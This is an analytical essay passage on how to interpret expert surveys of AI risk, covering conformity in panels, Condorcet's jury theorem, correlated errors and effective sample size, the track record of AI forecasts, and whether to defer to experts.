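People may change their estimates because an argument persuades them or because they want to agree with those around them. Many surveys would record both as the same change. Someone who was persuaded should usually be able to say what changed her mind, and should keep her new estimate when she answers alone a month later. Someone who only wanted to fit in is more likely to go back to her old estimate. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, but people can also follow a majority in private because they assume the majority knows something they don't.

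To separate the effects of arguments from those of other people's opinions, researchers could randomly assign experts to see other experts' arguments, a histogram of those experts' answers, both or neither. If the histogram alone changed people's answers as much as the histogram and arguments together, the arguments probably added little. The MIT study showed its experts both in each round of feedback, so its results can't separate the two effects. Researchers would also need to vary which arguments people see, since a skilled speaker can make a weak argument persuasive.

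Both persuasion and conformity can break the independence that cultural consensus theory requires. Suppose the members of a panel know nothing about what their profession believes, so they guess the answers to a long list of yes/no questions. They then see the more common answer to each question. On each question, half of them adopt that answer and the rest keep their guesses. Any two members will both adopt the more common answer on a quarter of the questions, and will match by chance on half of the other questions. Their match rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625. Corrected for guessing, this is 0.25, which implies a competence of 0.5 even though they knew nothing.

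The data would also pass the eigenvalue test for a single strong factor. With 29 panellists, the model could classify most answers with 99.9% confidence, even though the first-round majorities had arisen by chance. If the panellists sincerely adopted the majority answers, the model would correctly describe what they believe now. It would be wrong only if taken to describe beliefs that the profession already shared.

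To learn what a group believed before a discussion, researchers should fit the consensus model to the first-round answers. They can fit it again to later answers to see what the discussion changed. Even first-round answers from lab staff would reflect earlier discussion, because many of them have been talking about AI risk with one another for years.

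## When is agreement evidence that a belief is true?

Agreement is evidence for a belief only when people would be less likely to agree on it if it were false. That depends on how good their judgment is and how they came to agree. For example, a panel whose members copy the majority can reach near-perfect agreement without learning anything about AI.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out the most favourable case in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a yes/no question with a correct answer, and it has two conditions. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, with the same probability for everyone. Their errors must also be independent, so that one voter's mistake tells you nothing about whether the others are mistaken. If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and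 the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. (The group needs an odd number of voters to rule out ties.)

Take 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so we add up the probabilities of exactly six, seven and so on up to 11. The probability of exactly k correct votes is

C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 11. The sum is 0.753, so the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

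The theorem also implies that majorities are less accurate than individuals when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and larger groups do worse. A survey can't show whether respondents are right 60% or 40% of the time, because a large group will split about 60 to 40 either way.

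### What shared sources do

Secret voting doesn't make voters' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods.

Suppose a thousand researchers judge a question after reading the same paper. In four cases out of five the paper is sound, and each researcher has a 70% chance of being right. In the fifth it is misleading, and each has a 30% chance. On average, a researcher is right 62% of the time. The majority is right about 80% of the time, because it fails whenever the paper misleads, and adding more readers of the same paper wouldn't change that. If the researchers' errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would make the majority almost always right.

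Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. If n people's errors have the same variance σ² and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m people with independent errors it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In the example of the paper, ρ is about 0.11, so the thousand readers are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If nine independent people were each right 62% of the time, their majority would be right 77% of the time, which is close to the true figure of 80%.

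AI Impacts received 1,489 answers to its latest extinction questions. Their worth as evidence about the risk depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Independent people that 1,489 respondents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,489 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

If the correlation is ρ, the effective number of respondents cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is 10, so fifteen people who had reached their views from separate evidence would provide stronger evidence than all 1,489 respondents. The large sample is still useful for estimating what researchers believe, though non-response is the main problem with that estimate.

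In cultural consensus theory, a higher correlation between people's answers makes those answers a better guide to what their group believes. Thirty people whose answers have an average correlation of 0.25 give a reliable estimate of that belief. But if their errors about the world have an average correlation of 0.25, they provide less evidence about what is true than four people whose errors are independent.

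AI researchers have many influences in common. AI Impacts surveys people who published at the same six venues, have presumably read many of the same papers, and often learned the subject from the same courses and textbooks. Lab staff at one company see the same internal test results, own shares in the same business and discuss AI risk in the same group chats. These influences could push estimates up or down. The ρ of 0.1 is only an illustration, because calculating ρ for forecasts of catastrophe would require knowing their errors, which nobody does.

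Discussion gives each person more evidence but makes everyone's evidence more alike. It can therefore improve individual judgments while making the number of people who agree less informative.

### The dissenter who is right

It is tempting to read a high competence score as expertise about AI, when it only reflects knowledge of the group's beliefs.

Suppose a large group shares an answer to each of 100 yes/no questions about AI, and 70 of those answers are correct. Dana answers all 100 questions correctly. She agrees with the group on 70, which gives her a competence of 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. Emil knows 90% of the group's answers and guesses the rest, so his competence is 0.9, although he is right on only about 68 questions. The consensus model gives Emil's vote about three and a half times the weight of Dana's. If the group were right on only half of the questions, Dana's competence and weight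 would both be zero.

Similarly, the doctors and midwives in Matlab would have lost marks for knowing that a retained placenta causes heavy bleeding if they had been scored against the beliefs of the lay women and traditional attendants.

Romney and colleagues could check competence scores against the correct exam answers, but nobody can do that for long-range AI risk. Someone with a low score on AI risk might be confused, or might have seen a danger (or a reason for calm) before everyone else did.

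### Questions that agreement can settle

For some questions, the answer a group shares is correct because the question is about the group's own norms or conventions. If the members of a team consider it unacceptable to release a model without outside tests, then it is unacceptable by the team's norms. A new employee who wants to learn those norms should ask the colleagues with the highest competence. The same applies to what a word means within a company or which problems staff are expected to report.

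Whether the untested model would hurt anyone is a different question, and the whole team can be wrong about it. People can also all be wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Whether companies should slow down is a mixed question because the answer depends on both how large the risk is and how much risk people should accept.

The jury theorem can also apply to norms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that the correct answer must not depend on the vote. A survey can reveal a norm that a team already has, but if the members invent the norm while discussing the questionnaire, there was no correct answer before that discussion.

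Some forecasting questions are settled by expert opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their agreement will settle the question even if they are mistaken about whether the system meets the institute's definition of AGI.

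### How expert forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about AI that can already be checked provide a partial test of expert agreement. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

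A reader pointed out in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The forecast was still too low, since the question was about the best score and not underlying ability, but five problems are weak evidence of how far off the experts were. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps for a different selection of problems.

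Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. According to Todd, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts on the forecasting panel were less sceptical, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040.

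Not everyone was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people whom the website AI Digest had recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
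| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, overestimated the pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace it described. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

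In the 2022 persuasion tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups erred in the same direction within each field, as one would expect if their members had relied on similar evidence.

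Some errors cancelled out, and the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But it didn't beat an algorithm that extended existing trends.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Forecasters who have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks may also be underestimating the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that AI will be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2035, and a 10% chance that AI that capable would cause one. Her forecast is 2%. If the record of underestimates persuades her to raise the first number to 40%, her forecast doubles to 4%. She has no reason to change the second number based on benchmarks, because it depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether people can control them and how governments respond.

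Benchmarks may not be a good guide to capability outside the test. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine-learning research, uses tidy problems with quick feedback, unlike real research in codebases with millions of lines.

Accurate predictions of benchmark results are also not a good reason to trust the gloomiest forecasters about catastrophe. Three quarters of the AI Digest forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, and the group was fairly accurate about 2025. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The persuasion tournament likewise found no link between short-range accuracy and views on extinction.

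Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. If one expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 1%, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second expert by only 1.1 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%.

### How far should anyone defer to the experts?

Some people regard expert estimates as the best available guide to AI risk, and others think they are too uncalibrated to carry any weight. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.)

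The main case for deferring to experts is that the alternatives are worse. Someone who ignores the experts has to rely on their own judgment or that of other laypeople, and the educated members of the public in the 2022 study were far less accurate than the experts and superforecasters. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* adds that developers may know about systems the public hasn't seen.

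Sceptics can reply that this advantage was measured on short-range questions. Extending a simple trend would have answered many of those questions at least as well, but there is no trend in past AI catastrophes to extend. Their best argument is that nobody has a record of forecasting events like human extinction, so a stated 10% chance has never been checked against outcomes. Expert opinion can also change quickly. In 2018 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, called scenarios in which a superintelligent AI threatens humanity unrealistic. By 2023 he was telling the Financial Times that society must protect itself, so a minister who deferred to him would have reached opposite conclusions in those two years.

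Bengio's 2023 argument answers part of the sceptics' case. He said of experts, "If we disagree it means we don't know", and concluded that people must therefore act to protect themselves. A lack of calibration is as much a reason to doubt anyone who says the risk is negligible as it is to doubt that the risk is 10%. However, the argument doesn't show how much protection is justified, and it would apply to any danger that experts dispute.

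Often the minister doesn't need to know which experts are right, because their estimates lead to the same decision. Suppose she values the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units, and a safety measure would halve the risk. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.2%. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, are both above that threshold. If the measure costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 2%, which lies between the two forecasts, so she has to decide which group to trust.

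She should also account for the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. If they measured variation as variance, the panel's combined forecast is about 40% wider than a typical member's. Someone who consults one expert and accepts that person's range will therefore be overconfident, even if the expert is honest about being unsure.

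Expert estimates are strong enough evidence that AI risk shouldn't be dismissed without further argument, though they are too weak to justify a costly policy that makes sense if the risk is 10% but not if it is 3%.

### Does perceived agreement change public opinion?

Most people never read a survey of AI researchers, but they may hear that experts agree. According to the gateway belief model, people's perception of how much experts agree influences their own beliefs about an issue, and those beliefs then influence which policies they support.

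Sander van der Linden and his colleagues tested the model in 2015 by telling people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In such experiments, learning about the agreement tends to correct people's underestimates of it, and some studies find that their attitudes then change too. Experiments are important because attitudes could also affect perceived agreement. People who already support a policy may assume that experts share their view, which is the false-consensus effect.

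The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that people accept or reject evidence of a consensus depending on whether it suits their political and cultural values, so publicising it could deepen divisions. Several experiments have instead found that such messages can reduce polarisation, but others have had mixed results. The effect on policy may also be small, because it has to pass through both steps. If a message raises perceived agreement by 10 points, and each step passes on 30% of the change, support for the policy rises by less than one point.

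Applying the model to AI risk is harder because researchers disagree so much. About half of the answers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster and about half gave less, so a campaigner and an opponent could each truthfully report the half that supports their case. Researchers could test how much this framing matters by showing the campaigner's statement to a random half of a public sample and the opponent's to the rest, then asking everyone how much experts agree and what governments should do.

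If the model is right, public agreement with experts adds little evidence that the experts are correct. When a million people worry about AI because they heard that researchers do, they are all relying on the same source, so their errors will be highly correlated with the researchers' errors.
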